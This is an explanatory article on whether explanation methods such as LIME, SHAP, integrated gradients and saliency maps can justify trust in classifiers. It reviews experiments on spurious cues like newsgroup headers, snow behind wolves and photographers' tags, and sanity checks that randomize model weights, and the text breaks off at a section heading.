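# Validating trust in a classifier through its explanations

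## How an explanation is supposed to justify trust

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image or a text, to one of a set of classes. Developers usually train it on examples that people have labeled, holding some back for testing. The model's accuracy on these held-out examples is the usual evidence that it works.

An explanation method takes a trained classifier and one of its predictions and describes what the prediction was based on, for example with a list of weighted words or a highlighted patch of a photograph. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed that people inspect such explanations to decide whether a classifier deserves trust and which of two classifiers to deploy. Their proposal was meant to address a particular weakness of held-out accuracy.

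Held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, so any quirks of the collection appear in both. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups. It reached 94% held-out accuracy. When they explained one of its predictions, the explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, gathered elsewhere in equal numbers, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

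A feature like this, which correlates with the class in the collected data but has no meaningful connection to it, is called a spurious cue. Snow in photographs of wolves is another example, and Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad wolf-and-husky classifier that relied on it. They also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number leaked the answer because it correlated heavily with the class to predict. When held-out data contain the cue, a model's reliance on it raises its measured accuracy. This does not depend on the model's size, so the argument applies beyond the newsgroup classifier, which is ten years old and was small even then.

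Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once deployed. A doctor might trust a "flu" prediction, for example, after seeing that it rested on sneezing and headache, with the absence of fatigue counting against it. Some predictions are worth acting on even when the model should not be trusted in general. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) imagine a two-class model that is right only half the time, with an explanation that lets users tell on which kinds of input it is usually right.

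Jacovi and Miller also distinguish trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is the model's capability to uphold a stated "contract", such as being correct or treating two groups of people equally. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by changing the model's capability, for instance by handicapping it, and seeing whether people's trust changes too. Trust that comes from a polished interface fails this test even if the model is excellent, because the interface would look just as good with a broken model. Likewise, if an explanation would look equally sensible whatever the model did, the trust it produces is unwarranted.

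Warranted trust in a model can come from its behaviour or its reasoning. Held-out accuracy is evidence of behaviour, and people who rely on it are trusting that the evaluation resembles the conditions of use. Explanations are attractive because they are meant to provide evidence of reasoning without requiring a second dataset.

### Three steps from an explanation to a decision

Someone who looks at a few explanations and then deploys the model has made an inference, and it has three steps:

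1. The explanation accurately represents what the model used for the prediction.
2. The person recognises whether that is a proper reason for the class.
3. Proper reasons on the inspected inputs imply good behaviour on other inputs.

Jacovi and Miller's conditions for trust based on reasoning are close to the opening pair. The user must understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match the user's prior beliefs about good reasoning. If the decision concerns a model rather than a single prediction, the user must also assume that the same reasoning applies to other inputs.

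Each of the three steps can fail even when the other two succeed. For example, an explanation may highlight words that the classifier ignored. Even a careful expert will then judge the classifier on words that did not affect its prediction, and expertise in the subject will not reveal the mistake.

Even an accurate explanation is of little use to a person who cannot tell a good reason from a bad one. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a decision tree small enough to read from top to bottom. If the task needs specialist knowledge, a layperson can follow every branch without knowing whether the branches make sense. An explanation may also take a form that leaves out what the person needs. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", highlighting patches of the image cannot show the reason, which is the tone of the whole picture. If the explanation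 highlights a vintage car, a viewer might well accept the car as the reason.

Even if the explanations are accurate and the person judges them well, they cover only the inputs that person inspected. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter near one input need not matter overall, and vice versa, so a classifier might use the words of the argument in ten messages and the header in the eleventh. They offered a partial remedy, a procedure for choosing which predictions to inspect. It computes explanations for a whole set of inputs and scores each feature by its total weight across them. It then picks inputs one at a time, always taking the one whose features not yet shown have the highest combined score. This greedy procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage for a given number of inputs. But it covers only features that appear in the explanations of the data at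 hand. If those inputs come from the same source as the training data, the procedure cannot reveal how the model treats inputs from elsewhere.

Doubting a classifier requires only two of the three steps. To doubt the newsgroup classifier, a person needs an accurate explanation and the knowledge that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and one or two clear cases are enough. To approve the classifier, the person must also extrapolate from the cases they have seen to those they haven't.

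### Computing the explanations

Most explanations that people use for this purpose are attributions, which score each part of an input by its importance to one prediction. As *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it, an attribution method takes the model and an input with $d$ features and returns $d$ numbers. For an image, software can draw these numbers over the picture as a saliency map. Wang and colleagues observe that the problem is underdetermined, because infinitely many sets of $d$ scores are possible for a single prediction. Every method therefore adds its own assumptions, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of them. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for one class.

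**Input gradients.** The simplest attribution is the partial derivative

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the score changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through a neural network yields the derivatives for all features at once. In effect the method replaces the model with a linear one that matches it near $x$, and takes the coefficients. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$.

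A well-known weakness of gradients is that they can be zero for a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 at $x = 0$.

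**Integrated Gradients.** Their own method avoids this by adding up gradients along the way to the input. The user chooses a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and the method averages the gradient over the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the rest, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the change in output. The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

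Integrated gradients attributes a prediction to features by comparing the input with a baseline that somebody has to choose, and the choice can change the result. Sarpong and Commey work through $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. The baseline $(0, 0)$ gives each feature ½, while $(1, 0)$ gives all the credit to $x_2$. Both attributions are valid because they compare the input with different things. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties, but others found counterexamples to the original claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods, though the baseline still has to be chosen.

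**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output of the model when one knows only the features in a set $S$. Start with no features, reveal them one at a time, and record how much each one moves the expectation. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

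$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. With two features this is the average of two differences: the effect of learning feature 1 when one knows nothing, and its effect when one already knows feature 2. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so for most models programs approximate the sum by sampling. They also commonly treat the features as independent, which lets them fill in the unknown ones with values from other examples, and this can produce combinations that never occur in real data.

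**Attention weights.** Many networks that process text, including the transformers behind current language models, compute attention weights as part of making the prediction. For each word the network produces a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{m})},$$

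with $m$ the length of the vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the network uses them to average the value vectors. Reading them as an explanation costs nothing, since the model has computed them anyway. But they describe an intermediate mixing operation, which a network repeats many times in many layers, and a large weight does not by itself imply that the output would change without the word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use attention as their cautionary case: researchers took it to be inherently interpretable, later studies cast doubt on that, and so any claim of this kind needs checking before anyone relies on it.

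**LIME.** The method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the inside of the model. For a text it works like this:

1. Describe the text by which words are present, ignoring whatever representation the classifier uses internally.
2. Make many altered copies, deleting a random selection of words from each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
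4. Give each copy $z$ a weight $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original $x$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ to the recorded outputs, allowing it at most $K$ words, so as to minimise the weighted squared error $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$. Here $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight from the previous step and $z'$ is the list of words present in the copy.

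The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of deleting words. The fit can be poor if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to $x$, though one can measure the error and show it to the user. Lundberg and Lee proved that with a different choice of weights, and no limit on the number of words, the same regression returns SHAP's values.

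### A two-word classifier by hand

A linear model with two features is enough to show how much depends on the choice of method. Take an invented classifier that counts two words and assigns a message to the atheism class when

$$f = 0.5 \times (\text{count of "belief"}) + 3 \times (\text{count of "Posting"}) - 6$$

is above zero. A message contains "belief" ten times and "Posting" once, so its score is $5 + 3 - 6 = 2$, and the verdict is atheism.

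The gradient ranks "Posting" (3) above "belief" (0.5), but gradient times input ranks "belief" (5) above "Posting" (3). Someone who checks whether the top-ranked word is a spurious cue would reject the model based on the gradient and perhaps accept it based on gradient times input.

For a linear model with features treated as independent, the SHAP value of a feature is $w_i(x_i - \text{mean of } x_i)$, where $w_i$ is its coefficient. If the average message contains "belief" eight times and "Posting" 0.2 times, then "belief" gets $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and "Posting" gets $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$, so the header word again ranks first.

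| Method | What the number measures | "belief" | "Posting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | change in score per extra occurrence | 0.5 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | contribution compared with a message that has neither word | 5 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | the same | 5 | 3 |
| SHAP | contribution compared with the average message | 1 | 2.4 |

All of these numbers are correct. The gradient measures the effect of deleting one occurrence of a word. Deleting the one "Posting" lowers the score to −1 and changes the verdict, whereas deleting one "belief" lowers it only to 1.5. Gradient times input measures the effect of deleting every occurrence. Deleting all ten occurrences of "belief" lowers the score to −3, a larger drop than deleting "Posting" can produce.

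Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with an example of two investments. The first returns 1.05 per dollar and the second returns 10, so the next dollar is better put in the second. But if the investor holds 100,000 dollars of the first and 1,000 of the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. Even for a model whose formula fits on one line, a ranking of features seems hard to use unless the reader has been told which comparison produced it.

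### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does with an input, while plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that the research literature often conflates the two.

The two-word classifier's explanation is faithful but implausible. The SHAP value of 2.4 for "Posting" follows from the model's arithmetic, but any reader will find the word an absurd reason for calling somebody an atheist. The explanation is useful because its absurdity exposes the classifier's flaw.

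Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, a system in which a separate component, trained on human-written justifications, writes a sentence to justify each prediction. The sentences will tend to sound right, but nothing in the training ties them to what the classifier did. If the classifier relied on the word "Posting", the component could still write a fluent sentence about arguments against the existence of God.

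They also invent a more troubling example, in which a heat map highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words had no bearing on any prediction. So even a measured benefit to users does not establish that an explanation is faithful. Faithfulness matters to anyone who wants to use the explanation to find out what the model relies on.

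People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model just by examining it more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People can rate how plausible an explanation is, but Ancona and colleagues warn that they will favour methods whose output matches their expectations over methods that reflect the network better. An explanation that looks wrong may therefore come from a bad model or a bad explanation method, and Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the two. An explanation that looks right may be a bigger problem, because it gives nobody a reason to check. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who consults a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it.

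Researchers have proposed several competing formal measures of faithfulness that don't depend on human approval. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will pass such tests in every case, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose some information about it. They would prefer to test how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or even a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

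## Early experiments in judging models by their explanations

The best evidence that inspecting explanations works comes from experiments in which explanations revealed problems that held-out accuracy hid. Most of these experiments are in the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method first with simulated users and then with people, who used it to choose between two classifiers, repair one, and diagnose another. Three years later, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used explanations to find flaws that nobody had deliberately introduced into image classifiers.

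### Simulated users

In their simulations, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They first tested whether LIME finds the words a model uses. This required models whose words could be read directly, so they trained linear classifiers and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, then used LIME to select ten words for each prediction. On average, LIME recovered over 90% of the words the model used. A simpler "greedy" method deletes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. It did much worse on decision trees because deleting a single word often doesn't change a tree's output.

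This is good evidence that the explanations are faithful to those models, though a ten-word decision tree can be understood without LIME. For the more complicated classifiers in the later experiments, there was no list of the words the model actually relied on to compare the explanations with.

The next simulation tested how well explanations help users decide whether to trust individual predictions. The researchers labeled a random 25% of the words untrustworthy and deleted them from each review. If this changed the classifier's prediction, they counted the prediction as one that a user should reject. The simulated user saw only the explanation, subtracted the weights of any untrustworthy words in it, and rejected the prediction if the remaining weights pointed to the other class. LIME led to better decisions than three rival methods for all four classifiers and both sets of reviews.

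The simulation closest to a deployment decision used planted cues, which are spurious features that experimenters add to the data so they know what a model might wrongly rely on. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten such features to the reviews. In the training and held-out data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so seeing one doubled the odds of the second class. In a separate, shifted test set, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of each class and carried no information.

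They then trained pairs of random forests, each a vote among 30 decision trees, until they found two whose held-out accuracy was within 0.1% and whose accuracy on the shifted test set differed by at least 5%. With only 320 held-out reviews, being within 0.1% means that both forests got exactly the same number right, so held-out accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. Some of the 5% was probably luck, since they kept training until they found a wide enough gap on a test set of only 400 reviews. That would make the simulated user's task harder, because the user can't detect luck from an explanation.

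The simulated user looked at explanations of a few held-out reviews and marked every artificial feature that appeared. It then counted how many predictions across all the held-out reviews would change without the marked features, and picked the forest with fewer. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than the greedy method did, however many explanations the user saw. A third method, which takes gradients from a single approximation of the whole classifier, did only slightly better than guessing.

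So explanations of held-out examples can contain information that held-out accuracy lacks about how accurate a classifier is on other data. But the simulated user recognised every planted cue it saw and rechecked all 320 predictions, so the simulation didn't test whether people can extract that information.

### Which explanations to show

SP-LIME is the name that Ribeiro and colleagues gave to their greedy procedure for choosing which explanations to show. It starts from a table with one row per input and one column per word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of word $j$'s weight in the explanation of input $i$, ignoring the sign. The importance of a word is

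$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}},$$

and the value of showing a set $V$ of inputs is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} I_j \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The procedure repeatedly adds the input that increases $c$ the most.

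Suppose that all weights are 1 and that "Posting" appears in the explanations of nine messages. Four of those explanations also contain "Host", and a different one also contains "church". The importances of the three words are 3, 2 and 1, respectively. A message with "Posting" and "Host" adds 5, so the procedure picks one of those first. The other three messages with both words now add nothing, and nor do the messages with "Posting" alone. The message with "church" still adds 1, so the procedure picks it next, whereas a random draw from the nine messages would have only a one-in-nine chance of picking it.

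The procedure reaches rare features efficiently, but it counts a word as covered after a single appearance, so a reader who overlooks "Host" the first time may not see it again. It also needs features that recur from one input to the next, as words do. A patch of one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by something like their colours and left the problem for later work.

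### Choosing and repairing a newsgroup classifier

For the experiments with people, Ribeiro and colleagues reused the classifier of atheist and Christian messages. They compared it with a second version, trained after they removed by hand many of the words that would not help classify other texts. They tested both versions on 819 web pages per class.

| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup messages | New web pages |
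|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would deploy the original classifier, even though it is 11.7 percentage points less accurate on the new pages. A gap that large across 1,638 pages is far too big to be chance.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each saw six messages with explanations of up to six words from each classifier, side by side and in random order, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, with 100 people in each. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and the messages came from either the selection procedure above or a random draw. People were good at picking the better classifier in all four versions.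 They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with selected messages than with random ones.

No group saw the messages and predictions without explanations, so the experiment did not measure how much the explanations added. There is some indirect evidence that they added a lot. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still did not notice the serious problems in it. Many researchers had also published classifiers for this task without realising that they would not generalise.

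A more serious limitation is how the researchers made the better classifier. They removed words unrelated to the subject, and the workers presumably preferred the classifier whose words were more relevant to it. These are much the same judgement, so the workers were likely to agree with the researchers. No pair included a classifier whose words looked more sensible but which did worse on new pages. The greedy explanations also did well, which suggests that the worse classifier's use of irrelevant words was not hard to spot.

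The workers also had to choose between the two classifiers. The cleaned one was the right choice, but it got 31% of the new pages wrong, while its held-out accuracy suggested about 11%. It is reasonable to prefer it to the original, but relying on it because its explanations look sensible would be a mistake. The experiment did not test whether people would make that mistake.

The repair experiment started with only the original classifier. Each worker looked at ten of a classifier's predictions, each explained with ten words, and marked words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues started with ten workers and retrained the classifier without the words that each had marked, which produced ten new classifiers. Five more workers cleaned each of those, and five more cleaned each of the results, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages improved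 even though the workers did not know those pages existed, and it improved more when SP-LIME chose the messages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so a complete repair took just under 11 minutes.

Repair took several rounds partly because removing one cue can expose another. When Ribeiro and colleagues stripped the headers from the messages, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often, which don't help classify web pages either. The workers largely agreed about which words to remove. When SP-LIME chose the messages, they removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers picked 174 of those words.

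Later work on images also suggests that explanations help repair classifiers. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several ways of correcting classifiers that rely on a spurious cue, using small datasets in which the cue was very strong. Methods that used explanations generally outperformed the others. However, many of the methods needed labels showing which examples contained the cue, so somebody had to find it first.

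### Wolves and huskies

Ribeiro and colleagues used the wolf-and-husky experiment to test whether people could name a classifier's flaw. They trained the classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, eight of them correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow, classified as a husky, and a husky on snow, classified as a wolf. Participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing explanations, which highlighted the snow. Three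 evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each one mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped. More than half of these specialists had missed the snow, and nearly all of them named it afterwards.

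But 17 of the 27 distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation, and 12 had already suggested snow as the cue. The two errors were excellent clues because the background and the animal pointed to different answers in each. Someone auditing a real classifier would be lucky to find two such examples in ten, and would find none if every wolf in the held-out data stood on snow.

Everyone in this experiment saw only a bad classifier, so distrust was always the right answer. A person who distrusted any classifier after seeing odd patches highlighted would have scored perfectly. To rule out that participants were doing this, the experiment would have to show some of them a good classifier and count how many rejected it.

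### The photographer's tag

Ribeiro and colleagues made their wolf classifier bad on purpose, while Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a comparable flaw that had arisen by accident in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. They compared a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with an older Fisher vector classifier, which summarises the small-scale texture in several regions of the picture and applies a linear model to the summaries.

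The Fisher vector classifier and the network recognized horses almost equally well, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures.

To explain the predictions they used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides the output score among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit $j$ passes its share of the score, $R_j$, to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

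$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

For instance, if a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive 4 and 2. In this basic form, the pixel scores add up to the output.

The saliency maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but on some pictures the maps for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag because they came from the same online archive of horse photographs. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

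Lapuschkin and colleagues then altered the pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". These tests show that the tag changed the classifier's output, whether or not the attribution method is faithful in general. This matters because a saliency map alone could be misleading, especially since researchers reported in 2026 that watermarks attract attribution in any model.

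Researchers call this kind of reliance on an unintended cue a Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces, and could not answer when he could not see them. Erasing the tag revealed the classifier's reliance on it in the same way.

The tag cannot explain all of the Fisher vector classifier's score on horses, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. The saliency maps suggested that it also used the hurdles at riding competitions. Both this classifier and the network found horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles themselves, and that the network was responding to horses photographed from the front in mid-jump. This conclusion is plausible,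 but it rests on the saliency maps, whereas the finding about the tag is supported by tests on altered pictures.

### Sorting thousands of saliency maps

Somebody had to look at the right pictures to find the tag, and experts cannot study every map for every class. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups saliency maps so that a person need only look at each group. It works as follows:

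1. Compute a saliency map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and record the links in a matrix $W$, with $w_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding each map's number of links.
5. Use the eigenvalues to estimate the number of groups, sort the maps into them, and show the groups to a person.

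The eigenvalues are informative because $L$ has exactly one zero eigenvalue for every group of maps with no links to the rest. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so one looks instead for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. (In practice the researchers used a rescaled version of $L$, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse pictures into four groups. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, the tag in upright pictures in the third, and the tag in wide pictures in the fourth. Neither the photographs themselves nor the network's maps fell into such groups. The researchers already knew about the tag from earlier work, so this tested SpRAy against a known answer.

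SpRAy also revealed a flaw in the neural network that the researchers had not known about. The network's maps for aeroplanes fell into distinct groups, and in one group the highlights lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. When the plane is in the sky, this padding produces smooth blue bands, and the network had learned to use these bands to recognise aeroplanes.

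Lapuschkin and colleagues also checked this by altering the pictures. Filling the bands with random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most. A random plain colour lowered it less, and sky blue less still. In pictures without an aeroplane, plain bands of a suitable colour raised the score. The network did not depend mainly on the bands, but they warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky might set off many false alarms.

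This is probably the best single argument for using explanations. The flaw was real and previously unknown, it was in the better of the two classifiers, and the network's score of 88.08% on aeroplanes did not reveal it. It is a weaker argument for the usual practice of looking at some explanations and forming an impression, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected the network's maps by hand for all 20 classes and missed the flaw.

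The tag and the bands stay in roughly the same place from picture to picture, which makes their saliency maps easy for SpRAy to group. But Delzer and Bender, who used SpRAy to find which pictures contained a spurious cue, report that it struggles with complex features and with severe imbalance, where very few examples lack the cue. Held-out accuracy is also least able to expose a cue when the imbalance is this severe.

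### How the researchers knew which models were bad

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew about the flaw before anyone looked at an explanation. They had planted the artificial features and selected the images with snow, and they had found the newsgroup headers and the photographer's tag in earlier analyses. This is a sensible way to test a method, since the test needs a known answer. But it favors flaws that somebody has already found, and finding one without a hint may be much harder.

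The flaws were also obvious once highlighted, since anyone can see that a copyright tag is not part of a horse. But Delzer and Bender mention networks that "detected" cancer from staining patterns particular to a laboratory or scanner. The stain covers the same tissue as the signs of disease, so an accurate saliency map could look reassuring by highlighting the region a pathologist would want, even though the network was responding to the tint.

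In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the neural network Inception classified a picture containing an acoustic guitar as an electric guitar, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They argue that this explanation should increase trust in the network because it shows the mistake was reasonable. The mistake may be reasonable, but they did not test whether the network did well on other pictures of guitars. The experiments in which people judged models were all about finding or avoiding a bad one, and none measured how often a model with sensible explanations works.

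Testing the newsgroup classifiers on new web pages established which one was better. The workers had chosen without those pages, quickly and at little cost, and they could identify the words that caused the trouble, which an accuracy figure doesn't show. But only the test showed that they were right, and that the classifier they preferred still failed on almost a third of the pages. The method's introductory web page, *LIME*, similarly advises measuring accuracy as well, but not making it the only basis for trust.

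## Randomizing the model to see whether its explanation changes

Most of the experiments described so far explained models too complicated to read directly. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that their classifier relied on the photographer's tag by erasing the tag, but they had to suspect it first. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that requires no such suspicion, in which one replaces the model's weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. A trained neural network differs from an untrained one of the same design only in its weights, so if the explanation stays the same, it can't reflect anything the network learned.

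This test resembles Jacovi and Miller's test of whether trust is warranted, but after handicapping the model, one checks whether the explanation changes rather than whether people's trust does. Adebayo and colleagues tried it on a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. They used guided backpropagation to make a saliency map for one X-ray, then replaced all the network's weights with random numbers and made another map of the same X-ray. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor reassured by the first map would have been just as reassured by the second, even though it came from a network that had learned nothing.

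### Two tests

The first test randomizes the model's weights. One can randomize them all at once, or layer by layer from the output to the input, computing a new explanation after each step. Adebayo and colleagues call the layer-by-layer method cascading randomization. One can also randomize a single layer and leave the others as they were, to see how much the explanation depends on that layer.

The second test is to shuffle the labels of the training examples and train a new network of the same design on them. Since the shuffled labels are unrelated to the inputs, the network can only memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they got more than 95% of the training examples right, while their held-out accuracy was no better than guessing. They then compared these networks' explanations with those from networks trained on the true labels. If shuffling the diagnoses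 attached to a set of CT scans doesn't change the explanations, then the explanations contain no information about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

The label test takes much longer because it requires training a second network. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) notes that a network needs a long time and special settings to fit random labels.

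Adebayo and colleagues applied the weight test to Inception v3, a large network that recognises objects in ImageNet photographs, and randomized it in 17 steps. They applied both tests to smaller networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. The methods they tested included input gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, as well as four others:

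- **SmoothGrad** adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages their saliency maps.
- **Guided backpropagation** computes the gradient with one change. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Whenever the backward pass goes through such a unit, the method sets negative gradients to zero.
- **GradCAM** uses the last convolutional layer, which produces a set of coarse grids $A^k$, each responding to some pattern in the picture. The method weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells, adds them up, and keeps the positive part: $\max\big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)$ with $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial f/\partial A^k_{ij}$.
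- **Guided GradCAM** multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from before and after randomization by eye and with four measures of similarity. The first two are rank correlations, which measure how well the maps agree when their pixels are ranked by score. One uses the signed scores and the other uses their absolute values. The third is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The fourth divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions in which brightness changes within each cell (a "histogram of gradients"), and correlates the results, so it responds mainly to outlines.

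They also compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise to see how unrelated maps score, and all four average similarities were within 0.002 of zero. A similarity well above zero after randomization therefore means that something in the map has survived.

| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| GradCAM | Changes | Changes, and becomes more disconnected |
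| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still highlights the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and GradCAM pass the test, while guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM fail. Integrated gradients and gradient times input are harder to judge because the result depends on the measure. In Inception's maps for a bird, the bird's outline was still recognisable after several steps of randomization, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

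The measures also give conflicting results for GradCAM. By SSIM, its maps for Inception stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which is said to have failed the test. I would not read much into a method passing by any single measure.

### Why a map of edges looks convincing

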